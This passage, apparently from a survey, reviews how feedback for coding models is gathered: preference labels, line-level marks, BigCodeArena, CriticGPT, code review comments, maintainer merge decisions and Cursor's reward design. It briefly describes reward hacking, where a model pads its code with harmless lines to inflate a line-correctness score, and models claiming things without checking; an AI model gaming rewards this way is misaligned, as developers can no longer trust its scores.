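A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones. With strength included, choices and scores did equally well, since the 0.3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. Combining the two did a little better than either alone.

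Weighting preferences by strength works only if raters mean the same thing by "much better". In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale AI tended to give strong preferences, while those managed by another company, Translated, tended to stay near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in how the companies trained their raters may be part of the reason, though the two groups also judged different material. A developer who pools labels from two suppliers should check whether both groups use the scale the same way before weighting the loss by preference strength.

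Written explanations did worse as training data. Wang and Bukharin's team trained another kind of model to write out a rater's justification and then name the winner. It scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The team cautions that the set was small and the explanations had no fixed structure. Explanations still help people audit the labels, because they can show that a rater chose a function because of its comments.

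It is uncertain how far these results apply to code, because HelpSteer2-Preference left out coding requests. Its raters also scored the responses immediately before choosing between them, which may have made their choices more careful than they would have been without scoring. NVIDIA's researchers have since stopped using RewardBench, partly because the best models score above 95% on it and partly because some right and wrong answers differ in format, so a model can pick the right one without judging the content. A developer can reasonably choose the rating format that raters find easiest to use, as long as it records how much better one response is than the other.

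### Marking the faulty line

A rater's preference for the plain function over the tidy one does not show which lines of the tidy one are wrong. In *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, Wong and Tan (2025) asked raters to mark each line as correct or wrong. Their method, cRLHF, estimates each rater's reliability and then combines the marks using Bayes' theorem.

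If rater i is right with probability p_i, the mark counts for log(p_i / (1 − p_i)), positive when the rater calls the line correct and negative when the rater calls it wrong. Take one rater who is right 80% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. The better rater says that the return line is wrong, and the other two say that it is correct:

```
80% rater, "wrong":      −1.39
60% rater, "correct":    +0.41
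60% rater, "correct":    +0.41
total:                   −0.57

probability that the line is correct = sigmoid(−0.57) = 36%
```

When votes are weighted by reliability, a better rater can outweigh the majority, and a rater who is right half the time has no weight. Wong and Tan planted 19 questions with known answers at the start and raised or lowered each rater's reliability estimate according to their answers. Their printed update rule gives an infinite adjustment when the answer is certain, so anyone who copies the method will need to use a fixed step instead.

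The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If four raters who are each right 70% of the time all call the return line correct, the formula gives a 97% chance that it is. That figure is far too high if all four forgot about the n = 0 case.

The last step of the method, which scores a program by the share of its lines that are correct, is harder to defend. The tidy function has three lines, one of them wrong, and gets 0.67. A 20-line function with the same single bug would get 0.95, although it fails on exactly the same input. A model trained on this score could raise it by padding its code with harmless lines, a simple case of reward hacking. Line marks seem more useful for locating a fault, with a separate verdict on whether the whole program works.

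In this small experiment, ten students, ranging from beginners to experts, marked solutions to 15 programming problems for each model. Across 17 models, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points on each of two standard tests, and about half of the models improved. When a model had 100 attempts, the gains were 0.6 to 1.2 points. Wong and Tan did not compare their weighting with a simple majority vote, so the results cannot show whether estimating reliability helped.

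### Letting raters run the code

Raters who run code judge it better than raters who only read it, as Gong and colleagues found for single Python functions. Judging a web page or a game from its code alone is nearly impossible. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to whole programs on a public website, where a visitor types a request and receives programs from two unnamed models. The site runs both and shows the results at the same time, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor can click through the programs and edit the code before voting for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad".

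The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, and the researchers kept 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had run. Two experts with over five years of programming experience then judged 470 of these comparisons without seeing the original votes. They had up to ten minutes per comparison and had to run everything.

| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and the original voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
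| Expert 2 and the original voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The experts agreed with the voters, on average, exactly as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use less expensive raters with better tools. However, the study did not compare engineers with crowd workers. The researchers advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 experienced volunteers to contribute votes, so many of the original voters could program. Where the experts disagreed, both programs often worked but handled inputs or error messages differently, which is partly a matter of taste.

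Zhuo and colleagues did not ask people to vote without running the code, so the human results cannot show how much running it helped. They did make that comparison with model judges, and 13 of 15 agreed with the human votes more often when they could see the results of running the code. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so seeing the results does not help a model that cannot interpret them.

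Letting raters run code does not ensure that they test it. Of the recorded sessions in which visitors used a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less. That is enough time to see that a page is broken, but probably not enough to think of an unusual input.

### Ties, skipped items and separate questions

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA did not let raters call two answers equal, so that they would look harder for differences. Even so, 22% of the pairs had an average preference of zero because raters had leaned slightly in opposite directions, and Wang and colleagues left those pairs out of training.

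Forcing raters to choose is riskier when they cannot see the relevant difference at all. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study called some security pairs equal. If they had been made to choose, they might have picked the version that looked better, and nobody could have told from the labels that they had found no flaw.

A rating of "equal" can also mean that both programs work, that both fail, or that the rater cannot tell. BigCodeArena separates "tie" from "both bad", which helps because two broken programs provide little information about correctness. Raters who cannot tell should be able to skip the item without losing pay, or they will guess. NVIDIA allowed skipping, but it also removed any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid answer. This may remove the hard cases where a reward model most needs guidance.

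Asking about one criterion at a time avoids much of this trouble. Yasunaga and colleagues asked whether the first answer was correct, whether the second was correct, and only then which was better. If both are correct, the final choice is a preference between working solutions. If only one is correct, raters don't need to consider style to choose the better answer. BigCodeArena's voters could also judge correctness, efficiency and ease of maintenance separately, but these questions were optional.

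### Showing raters a model's critique

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether a model could help people find bugs (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers trained CriticGPT to critique code, partly on examples in which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

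CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to reject good code. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then, so a new experiment would probably find that the model has a larger advantage in bugs caught. It is less clear whether people would still reduce the false alarms of today's models, because they may defer to a critic that is usually right.

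Not all developers have since adopted such help. NVIDIA banned AI tools for HelpSteer3-Preference, which its raters began labelling in August 2024. A ban is hard to enforce on people working at home, but it avoids a real risk. If five raters read the same critique, they can all repeat its mistake, which raises agreement while lowering accuracy. It is safer to record each rater's verdict before showing the critique and again afterwards. The developer can then see how often the critique changed a rater's mind and whether the change was for the better.

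### A labelling sheet for one pair

The following sheet applies these choices to the two `last_items` functions. The rater sees them in random order, without their authors' names, and can run both. Here A is the tidy version.

| Field | Instruction to the rater | One rater's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Skip this item at full pay if you have not written Python in the past year. | Accepts the item |
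| Criterion | For every list and every n from 0 to the list's length, does the function return exactly the last n items? Answer separately for A and B: yes, no or cannot tell. | A: no. B: yes. |
| Evidence | For each "no", give an input that fails. For each "yes", list the inputs you ran, including the smallest and largest n. | A: `last_items([1, 2, 3], 0)` returns `[1, 2, 3]`, not `[]`. B: ran n = 0, 1 and 3 on the same list. |
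| Tie rule | Do not choose a winner here. Two "yes" answers or two "no" answers count as a tie. "Cannot tell" does not. | No tie |
| Confidence | How likely is each answer to be right, from 50% to 100%? | A: 99%. B: 95%. |
| Preference | Suppose both functions worked. Which would you rather maintain, and why? | A, because it is shorter and states its types. |
| Escalation | Does the item need a specialist, or is the criterion unclear? | No |

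Suppose two other raters run only n = 2 and answer "yes" for both functions. A majority vote would record a tie. Under the sheet's rules, a program runs the first rater's failing input instead. If the function fails as described and the criterion covers that input, the result overrides any number of "yes" answers, and the pair enters the correctness data with B as the winner. The preference for A goes into a separate data set and never decides correctness.

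An item goes to a more experienced engineer when a rater answers "cannot tell", or answers "no" without finding an input that fails. Anything that touches passwords, permissions or outside input goes to a security specialist, even if all the raters agree, because generalists may all have missed the same flaw. If raters disagree about what the criterion means, for instance whether n may exceed the length of the list, the person who wrote the criterion should rewrite it and send the item out again.

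About one item in ten should be seeded, meaning that the developer already knows the answer from tests or a proof. The tidy version should be correct in some seeded items, and both versions should work in others, or raters will learn to distrust tidy code on sight. Seeded items also let the developer check whether raters' stated confidence is accurate, since a rater should be right on about nine in ten of the seeded items they mark 90%.

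A handful of seeded items will not rank raters reliably. A rater who gets 15 out of 19 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 57% and 92%. With 79 out of 100 right, the range narrows to between 70% and 86%, but if one item in ten is seeded, the rater has to label a thousand items to reach 100 seeded ones. A developer should therefore include more seeded items in a rater's first few days.

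## Code review comments as training data

Engineers have already written millions of comments on each other's code, whereas they have to be paid to fill in a labelling sheet. Public projects on GitHub store these comments next to the code they refer to, so anyone can collect them. The reviewers often know the project well and have to work with the code afterwards. However, they wrote for colleagues who could open the rest of the code base and ask what a comment meant, and a model usually can't do either.

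### From a pull request to a training example

Most research on these comments uses CodeReviewer, a data set that Li, Lu and colleagues released in 2022. It covers popular GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Each example has up to three parts: the submitted code (usually a diff, which shows the edited lines and a few around them), the reviewer's comment, and the author's revised code.

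*Code Review Automation* (Tufano, Dabić and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to train on such examples. In comment generation, a model learns to write the comment from the submitted code. In code refinement, it learns to write the revision from the code and the comment. A developer could also turn an example into a preference pair, with the revised code as the better version. The studies below trained models to imitate reviewers and did not train reward models, so they give only indirect evidence about using examples as preference pairs.

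Automatic collection picks up a lot of unwanted material. Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, started from CodeReviewer's 150,406 training examples for code refinement. They removed 1,207 comments by bots and 7,322 that contained a code edit but no words. Models trained on the wordless comments had tended to copy the submitted code instead of commenting on it. For a preference pair, though, an explicit edit is about the clearest judgement a reviewer can give, so whether to keep an example depends on what the model is supposed to learn.

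Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, give one usable and one unusable example. In the usable one, a Java developer had edited a line that creates a list with a single item:

```java
// submitted
new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(new ProtocolConfig[]{new ProtocolConfig(protocol)}))

// what the reviewer proposed
new ArrayList<>(Arrays.asList(new ProtocolConfig(protocol)))
```

A reviewer pointed out that `Arrays.asList` accepts the item directly, without building an array first, and supplied the shorter version. Anyone who knows Java could make this comment from the submitted line alone, and the author knows what to change.

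In the unusable example, a developer added a line that set the `useWriterSchema` flag to true, and the reviewer asked, "Why do we have this flag?" The question is sensible in a review because it might lead the developer to remove the flag or document it. But the reviewer doesn't point out a fault or request a change, and the same question could apply to almost any flag in any program. A model trained on many comments like this can do fairly well by asking vague questions.

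### How much of the data is unsuitable

Researchers at first underestimated how many irrelevant comments code review datasets contain. *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) reported that only "a small percentage" of irrelevant comments had survived its filters, and predicted that they would not be a serious problem for models. Later audits found far more. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest share.

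| | Tufano and colleagues | Chunhua Liu and colleagues | Centellas-Claros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,291 Java examples from the test sets of three tools | 270 comments from CodeReviewer's training set | 383 comments from the same training set |
| Raters | Two of five authors on each example | Two authors on 50 comments, one on the other 220 | Two postgraduate researchers on each comment |
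| Agreement | Conflicts on 53% of examples; no kappa | Kappa 0.57, then 0.83 after discussion | Kappa 0.76 |
| Unsuitable | 574 (25%) | 98 (36%) | 184 (48%) |

These agreement figures do not all measure the same thing. Tufano and colleagues' raters invented their own labels for the type of change, and any difference in those labels counted as a conflict, so the 53% figure greatly overstates their disagreement about suitability. Chunhua Liu's two raters reached 0.83 by discussing the same 50 comments, so that figure does not show how well they would have agreed on new ones. The 0.57 is more informative because it shows that two people with more than five years of programming experience, working from a written definition, agreed only moderately on which comments were usable.

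The 25% is not an estimate for any single data set, because it pools three test sets and two tasks, and the researchers deliberately drew about half the examples from cases that a model had got right. For comment generation in CodeReviewer alone, they rejected 132 of 412 examples, or 32%. (Centellas-Claros and colleagues quote the earlier audits as 38% for Tufano and 25% for Liu, apparently the wrong way round.)

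Both of the other samples came from CodeReviewer's training set, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 36% and 48%. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 31% to 42% and 43% to 53%, don't overlap. The definitions differ, however. Chunhua Liu and colleagues asked whether a comment clearly requests an improvement to the code. Centellas-Claros and colleagues also asked whether a model that sees only the diff could be expected to produce the comment. Their 184 unsuitable comments break down as follows:

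| Reason | Comments | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | 98 | A question (56) or a passing remark (32) |
| Depends on something outside the diff | 61 | A problem elsewhere in the same file (14) |
| Unclear | 25 | A comment too vague to act on (20) |

Without the 61 comments that depend on unseen context, the unsuitable share falls to 123 of 383, or 32%. That is close to what the other two audits found in CodeReviewer.

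Many of the rejected comments are good reviewing. Suppose a reviewer of the tidy `last_items` function writes, "We already have a helper for this." That may be the most valuable comment in the review, but if a model's input is only the function, it contains no evidence of the helper. Training on enough such comments may teach the model to claim that helpers exist without checking. A coding agent that can search the repository could check, so the comment would be a good training example for it if the data set includes the repository as it stood on the day of the review.

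*Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) used a much looser definition and found a much lower figure. It used Llama 3.1 to judge all 176,613 of CodeReviewer's code refinement examples and dropped only the 5,895 comments (3%) that scored below 4 out of 10 for relevance, such as "This is gross". Llama 3.1 classified a quarter of all comments as requests for clarification and gave them an average relevance score of 8.3. The stricter audits reject such questions as training data, although they are highly relevant to the code by this measure.

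In the same exercise, about 80% of comments concerned refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 19% concerned bugs, with some comments counted under both. A model trained on this data will learn mostly about how engineers prefer to structure code and less about whether the code works.

These counts depend on one model judge, Llama. Its labels agreed well with two of the researchers' labels on 100 comments, with a kappa of 0.82 for the kind of comment and 0.85 for relevance. Kappa for civility was 1.00, but only about 1% of comments in the data set are uncivil, so that figure may depend on a single uncivil comment. The 1-to-10 scores seem less reliable. When two other models scored 1,668 comments, their scores had a correlation with Llama's of only about 0.6 for relevance and 0.33 for conciseness.

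The unsuitable examples that would most harm preference pairs are those in which the author revised the code but did not do what the reviewer asked. Tufano and colleagues found 74 of these among the 964 code refinement examples they inspected. In CodeReviewer, the figure was 49 of 514, about one in ten. The revised version may still be better than the original, but the comment does not explain why, so a developer who uses the comment as the reason for the preference will be teaching the model something false.

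### Cleaning the data with a language model

Reading every comment manually is expensive. CodeReviewer's training and validation sets for comment generation hold about 128,000 comments. Chunhua Liu and colleagues assume that each takes one minute to read, so an audit would take more than 2,100 hours and cost about $213,000 at $100 an hour. They spent $50 to have GPT-3.5 audit the comments instead.

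The researchers gave each model the definitions of usable and unusable comments and compared its classifications with their own labels for the 270 comments. The two best filters made opposite kinds of mistakes.

| | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of kept comments that were usable (precision) | 63 of 74 (85%) | 146 of 194 (75%) |
| Share of usable comments that the filter kept (recall) | 63 of 172 (37%) | 146 of 172 (85%) |
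| Unusable comments removed | 87 of 98 (89%) | 50 of 98 (51%) |
| Training set left, out of 117,739 | 39,625 | 87,872 |

GPT-3.5 removed 87 bad comments and left a fairly clean set, but it also removed 109 good ones. Llama 3 removed far fewer good comments but left in about half of the bad ones.

These two filters were given only the comment. When the models were also given the code, precision fell from 85% to 76% for GPT-3.5 and from 75% to 67% for Llama 3, but GPT-3.5 kept 58% of the usable comments instead of 37%. Without the code, a filter can judge a comment only by its wording, such as whether it is a question or a request. The models often accepted questions that contained technical terms, such as one asking why an earlier version had not set a particular option. A comment-only filter can't check whether a comment is correct, or whether it depends on code outside the diff.

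Centellas-Claros and colleagues tried to fix the second problem by adding their categories to the instructions, and found little improvement. When GPT-3.5 could see the code, 56% to 60% of the comments it accepted were usable, compared with 52% of all 383 comments in their own dataset. GPT-4o-mini was much stricter. Given only the comment and the basic definitions, it accepted 45 of the 383 and rejected four in five of the usable ones. These are old models, and current ones should be better at judging whether a comment follows from the code, but someone would still need to decide whether a good question counts as usable.

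Even crude cleaning improved the models trained on the data. Chunhua Liu and colleagues trained the CodeReviewer model, which shares its name with the data set, on the full data, on each cleaned set, and on random samples matched in size to the cleaned sets. They compared its comments with the human ones using BLEU-4, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 100. Two of the researchers then rated 100 comments from each of three versions of the model without knowing which version had produced them.

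| Training data | BLEU-4, all test comments | BLEU-4, usable test comments | Informativeness (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5.73 | 6.17 | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Cleaned by GPT-3.5 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 4.27 | 2.77 |
| Random sample, same size | 5.63 | 6.20 | – | – |
| Cleaned by Llama 3 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Random sample, same size | 5.63 | 6.18 | – | – |

Training on random samples gave no improvement, so the gain came from which comments the filters kept, not from using fewer. The stricter filter did better on every measure, although it discarded most of the good comments. With a dataset this large, losing good comments seems to matter less than keeping bad ones. That may not hold for a company with only a few thousand reviews.

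In one case, a human reviewer had asked a developer to write variable names in a different style. The model trained on the full set generated the comment "What is the purpose of this line?", while the one trained on GPT-3.5's selection generated a comment with a new name for the variable.

Part of the gain in informativeness follows from the design, because the filter had selected comments with concrete suggestions and the raters gave such comments high scores. The raters did not judge whether the suggestions were correct, because that often requires knowledge of the wider project. A model could therefore have become more confident and specific without becoming a better reviewer.

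BLEU-4 is an even weaker guide, because a reviewer's comment is only one of several reasonable comments. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation of the CodeReviewer model, 42 of 100 generated comments applied to the code, but only 20 made the same point as the human reviewer. For the same reason, a reward model trained to prefer the human comment over every alternative would learn to reject many good comments.

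Researchers have also rewritten poor comments instead of deleting them. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced CuREV, a version of the data in which Llama 3.1 reworded every retained comment to be clearer, shorter and more polite. This made the comments too uniform, so Ben Sghaier and colleagues later left 92,894 good comments unchanged and had the model rewrite only the other 77,824, giving it ten randomly chosen good comments as examples each time. They report that models trained on either version outperformed those trained on the original.

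A model can safely rewrite a review comment that makes a clear request in clumsy English. If the comment is vague, the model has to infer what the engineer meant, so feedback attributed to the engineer comes partly from the model. AI developers who want expert feedback should keep the original comments alongside the rewritten ones and check a sample for changes in meaning.

### Giving experienced reviewers more weight

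Filtering treats all remaining comments as equally good. Lin, Thongtanunam and Treude (2024), in *Improving Automated Code Reviews*, used the reviewer's record in the project as a further sign of quality. Their first method repeated comments by experienced reviewers in the training data, raising the number of those comments by 400%. Reviewers counted as experienced if they had made at least 5% of the project's earlier commits (saved changes to the code), done at least 5% of its earlier reviews, or both.

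The later study by Lin and colleagues dropped the cut-off and gave each comment a weight based on two ratios:

```
authoring ownership = commits by the reviewer / all commits
reviewing ownership = pull requests the reviewer commented on / all closed pull requests
```

Both ratios count only what happened before the comment. If a folder had 200 earlier commits and the reviewer wrote 66 of them, authoring ownership is 0.33. The researchers calculated each ratio for the whole repository, for the top-level directory and for the folder that contains the file. They then multiplied the usual training loss by a weight:

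```
loss = e^(1 + ownership) × sum over the words of the comment of
       −log P(word | submitted code, earlier words)
```

Strictly, the sum runs over tokens, which are words or parts of words. A larger weight means that the model changes more when it fails to predict the comment. Two comments from the data show how this works:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Point of the comment | The program will crash if a value is null | A full stop would look better than a semicolon |
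| Authoring ownership of the folder | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Weight | e^1.33 = 3.78 | e^1.00 = 2.72 |
| Authoring ownership of the repository | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Weight | e^1.01 = 2.75 | e^1.00 = 2.72 |

Reviewer A's comment counts 39% more than Reviewer B's when comments are weighted by ownership of the folder, but only 1% more when they are weighted by ownership of the repository, although A clearly knows this part of the code. Even a comment from someone who wrote every commit could count at most 2.7 times as much as a newcomer's.

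The researchers trained 12 versions of the CodeReviewer model, weighted by authoring ownership, reviewing ownership, their average or the larger of the two at each of the three levels. They compared these with an unweighted version on the same 100 code changes.

| Out of 100 generated comments | Unweighted | Best weighted version | Average of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply to the code | 42 | 54 (+29%) | 48 |
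| Point out a functional issue, such as a logic error | 7 | 16 (+129%) | 11 |

The two headline gains, in applicable comments and in functional issues found, come from different versions. The version that used authoring ownership of the top-level directory wrote 54 applicable comments and found 12 functional issues. The version that used the average of both ratios for the folder wrote 46 applicable comments and found 16 functional issues.

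Two of the researchers, both former software engineers, judged the comments without knowing which model had written them. For applicability, they independently labelled 300 comments with a kappa of 0.67, resolved their disagreements, and then labelled 200 more with a kappa of 0.86. One of them labelled the other 1,100, and two colleagues reviewed the results. This evaluation is considerably better than the one in the first paper, where kappa for applicability was between 0.12 and 0.35.

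The sample is still too small to support the headline figures. The rise from 42 to 54 is just significant on the researchers' one-tailed test, at about p = 0.045, but that is weak evidence because it is the best of 12 attempts. The version weighted by authoring ownership of the whole repository should behave much like the unweighted model, since its weights are close to uniform for most comments. Yet it wrote only 37 applicable comments, which gives a sense of how much the counts vary by chance. It is more encouraging that all 12 versions found more functional issues than the unweighted model, though they shared most of their training and were tested on the same 100 changes.

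The first method's results are another reason for caution, because they changed when the models were retrained. Repeating experienced reviewers' comments had originally raised the number of applicable comments from 40 to between 43 and 45. When Lin and colleagues retrained those models for the later study, they counted 38, 40 and 44 applicable comments, against 42 for the ordinary model. The retrained models still gave reasons for more of their comments, 16 to 20 compared with 8 for the ordinary model.

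A further experiment could settle whether reviewers' experience is responsible for the gains. It would assign the same weights to reviewers at random and repeat each training run several times. If the randomly assigned weights worked equally well, the gains would not depend on who wrote the comments.

### Whether experience predicts a useful comment

Lin and colleagues also compared the reviewers' own comments. They classified 88 comments by people with no earlier commits or reviews in the project and 88 by people whose ownership was far above average on all six measures, without seeing who had written each one. The experienced reviewers explained their reasons more often, by 34 percentage points. They also pointed out functional defects and logic errors more often, while the newcomers commented more on names and formatting.

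This is evidence of a difference, but only between extremes. The two groups the researchers sampled make up less than 1% of the training data. Most of the weighting concerns people in between, whom the comparison did not include. The researchers also classified comments by topic but did not check whether the comments were correct.

Earlier studies that Lin and colleagues cite support a link between reviewers' experience and the usefulness of their comments, but differ on which kind of experience matters. At Microsoft, reviewers who had worked with a file before gave more useful comments on it. In the open-source project OpenDev, a reviewer's general coding experience had the largest positive effect on usefulness, while experience with the particular file had no significant effect. *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (2024) cites another study that associates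 review quality with both familiarity with the code and the thoroughness of the feedback.

Some of this work counts a comment as useful if the author changed the code in response. But authors may make a change because the reviewer is senior, a form of social bias, so a comment could count as useful even if it was wrong.

Ownership also misses a lot of expertise. A security specialist who joins a project to review one change has an ownership of 0.00 and gets the same weight as a beginner. An engineer with 5% of the commits in a huge project may know far more than someone with 50% in a small project. The reviewing ratio counts a pull request if the reviewer left any comment, so a "looks good" comment counts as much as a page of analysis. People who use several accounts lose part of their record.

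The weight depends on who wrote the comment, not on its content. If the person who asked about the `useWriterSchema` flag owned most of that folder, weighting would increase the influence on training of a comment that the audits would remove. Filtering before weighting would avoid this, but neither team tested the combination.

Experienced reviewers also know more about the code outside the diff, so their best comments are probably the hardest for a model to infer from the diff. Lin and colleagues accept that missing context limits their method. Giving these comments extra weight without supplying the context could teach a model to sound as confident as an expert when it lacks the expert's knowledge.

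A developer can test the link between ownership and quality before relying on it. A few hundred comments across the full range of ownership would be enough for a first look. Engineers who know the project but cannot see the reviewers' names would judge whether each comment was correct and worth acting on. If the share of good comments barely rises with ownership, the weights should stay equal.

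## Merge decisions and everyday acceptance as labels

Every code review ends in a decision to merge the pull request or close it, which is much easier to collect than the comments. Code editors record a similar decision many times an hour, whenever a programmer accepts or dismisses an AI model's suggestion. But these engineers aren't answering a fixed question, so a rejection can mean that the code is wrong or that a colleague has already fixed the problem.

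### What maintainers turn down after the tests pass

AI developers often judge a code change by running tests on it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would agree with the tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest used GitHub to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. They could accept a change or request revisions, and they gave a main reason for each request.

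The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Before this adjustment, acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score. Afterwards it was 24.2 points below. These two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

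```
problems where the change passed the tests:    57.6%
problems where a maintainer accepted it:       22.7%
gap before adjustment:     57.6 − 22.7       = 34.9 points
adjusted acceptance:       22.7 / 0.68       = 33.4%
gap after adjustment:      57.6 − 33.4       = 24.2 points
```

METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. This seems safe, because maintainers who looked at failing changes for 27 problems found only one where the tests had failed a valid solution.

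The adjustment is less reliable. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The division also assumes that the maintainers were as strict with good AI changes as with good human ones.

Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for requesting revisions:

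- The change did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for failure varied between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than its predecessor, but many more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. All five models are now far behind the best ones, so 24 points is not an estimate for current models. The study still shows that merge decisions cover things that test results do not, including matters of style and the wrong behaviour that maintainers reported in changes that had passed every test.

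### Why 68% is not the maintainers' accuracy

The maintainers who turned down 32% of the human changes were requesting revisions rather than closing the pull request, so they were not necessarily wrong. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to something they would merge. In ordinary work the author would make the last edits and the maintainer would then merge the change, so GitHub would record it as accepted.

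The maintainers also had less information than usual. The projects' automated checks did not run on the old versions of the code, so METR just told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. Standards may also have changed since the original merges, in which case both decisions could have been right when the maintainers made them.

Since projects had merged all 47 human changes, the 68% can only measure how often maintainers turn down acceptable work, not how often they let bad work through.

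Four people are also too few to represent maintainers in general. METR divided the scikit-learn changes between that project's two maintainers, so it could not measure whether they agree. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference could come from the project or from the person.

A yes-or-no decision on a nearly finished change depends heavily on who makes it and when. As training data, the maintainers' ratings of how close each change was to being mergeable include information that the decision alone does not.

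### Rejections that are not about the code

Maintainers on GitHub often give no reason for merging or rejecting a pull request, whereas METR's maintainers had to. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from five coding agents, AI systems that edit code and submit the result themselves. From 9,799 closed pull requests with human comments, they examined 717 by hand, of which maintainers had rejected 353 and merged 364. Two people classified each one, and their agreement on the rejections had a kappa of about 0.90.

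| Why the pull request was rejected | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fault, such as a failing test or a reviewer's report that the change did not work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, a superseded change or a long silence | 110 | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

Suppose a developer labels all 3,620 rejected pull requests in the larger set "bad code". If the sample is representative, about 1,290 of them were rejected because somebody found a fault, about 1,130 were rejected for workflow reasons, and the other 1,200 were closed without a clear reason. The share of labels that reflect a real objection to the work is therefore between 36% and 69%, depending on why the unexplained pull requests were closed. Some of the duplicates may also be bad code, but their closure isn't evidence of that.

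Unsupported labels affect some agents more than others, so collecting more pull requests would not help. The last column below multiplies each agent's rejection rate by the share of its sampled rejections that showed a clear fault. It omits Claude Code, which had only eight rejections in the sample.

| Agent | Share of pull requests rejected | Sampled rejections with a clear fault | Implied share rejected for a clear fault |
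|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 46% | 37 of 153 (24%) | 11% |
| Copilot | 41% | 19 of 57 (33%) | 14% |
| OpenAI Codex | 29% | 54 of 113 (48%) | 14% |
| Cursor | 29% | 15 of 22 (68%) | 19% |

Devin has the highest rejection rate of the four but the lowest rate of rejections for a clear fault. The samples are too small to trust the ranking by clear faults, particularly for Cursor. But a reward model trained on the raw outcomes would probably learn to give lower scores to code that resembles Devin's, even though many of those rejections had more to do with how the projects run their reviews than with the code.

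Other studies also found that agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than the code, and a model cannot learn to write better code from such rejections. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 38% of 600 rejected pull requests had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer, and only 22% failed because of the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared 654 rejected pull requests from agents and people, and found that some reasons for rejection applied only to agents, including distrust of AI-written code.

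Merged pull requests also need to be sorted by whether a reviewer had to help. Of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues examined, 288 were merged without any visible revision after review, 56 (15.4%) needed a reviewer's help, and 20 were unclear. The agent revised its work after feedback in half of the 56 cases, and the reviewer edited the code directly in the other half. The help mostly concerned missing tests, the set-up of automated checks, or project conventions. Copilot accounted for 29 of the 56 cases and Codex for one.

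If a developer labels the agent's first version "good" because the pull request was eventually merged, the agent gets credit for the reviewer's work. Using the versions from before and after the review as a preference pair avoids this.

### Training on programmers' reactions at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains two of its models directly on how customers react. One, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

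Frequent bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. The following rewards achieve this, where p is the chance of acceptance:

```
accepted: +0.75      rejected: −0.25      nothing shown: 0

expected reward for showing a suggestion
    = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25
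```

Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.15, so it is better than showing nothing, but at a 10% chance the average is -0.15 and showing nothing is better. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever received a high reward. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code. This training needs no preference pairs or separate reward model, because the programmer's response determines the score.

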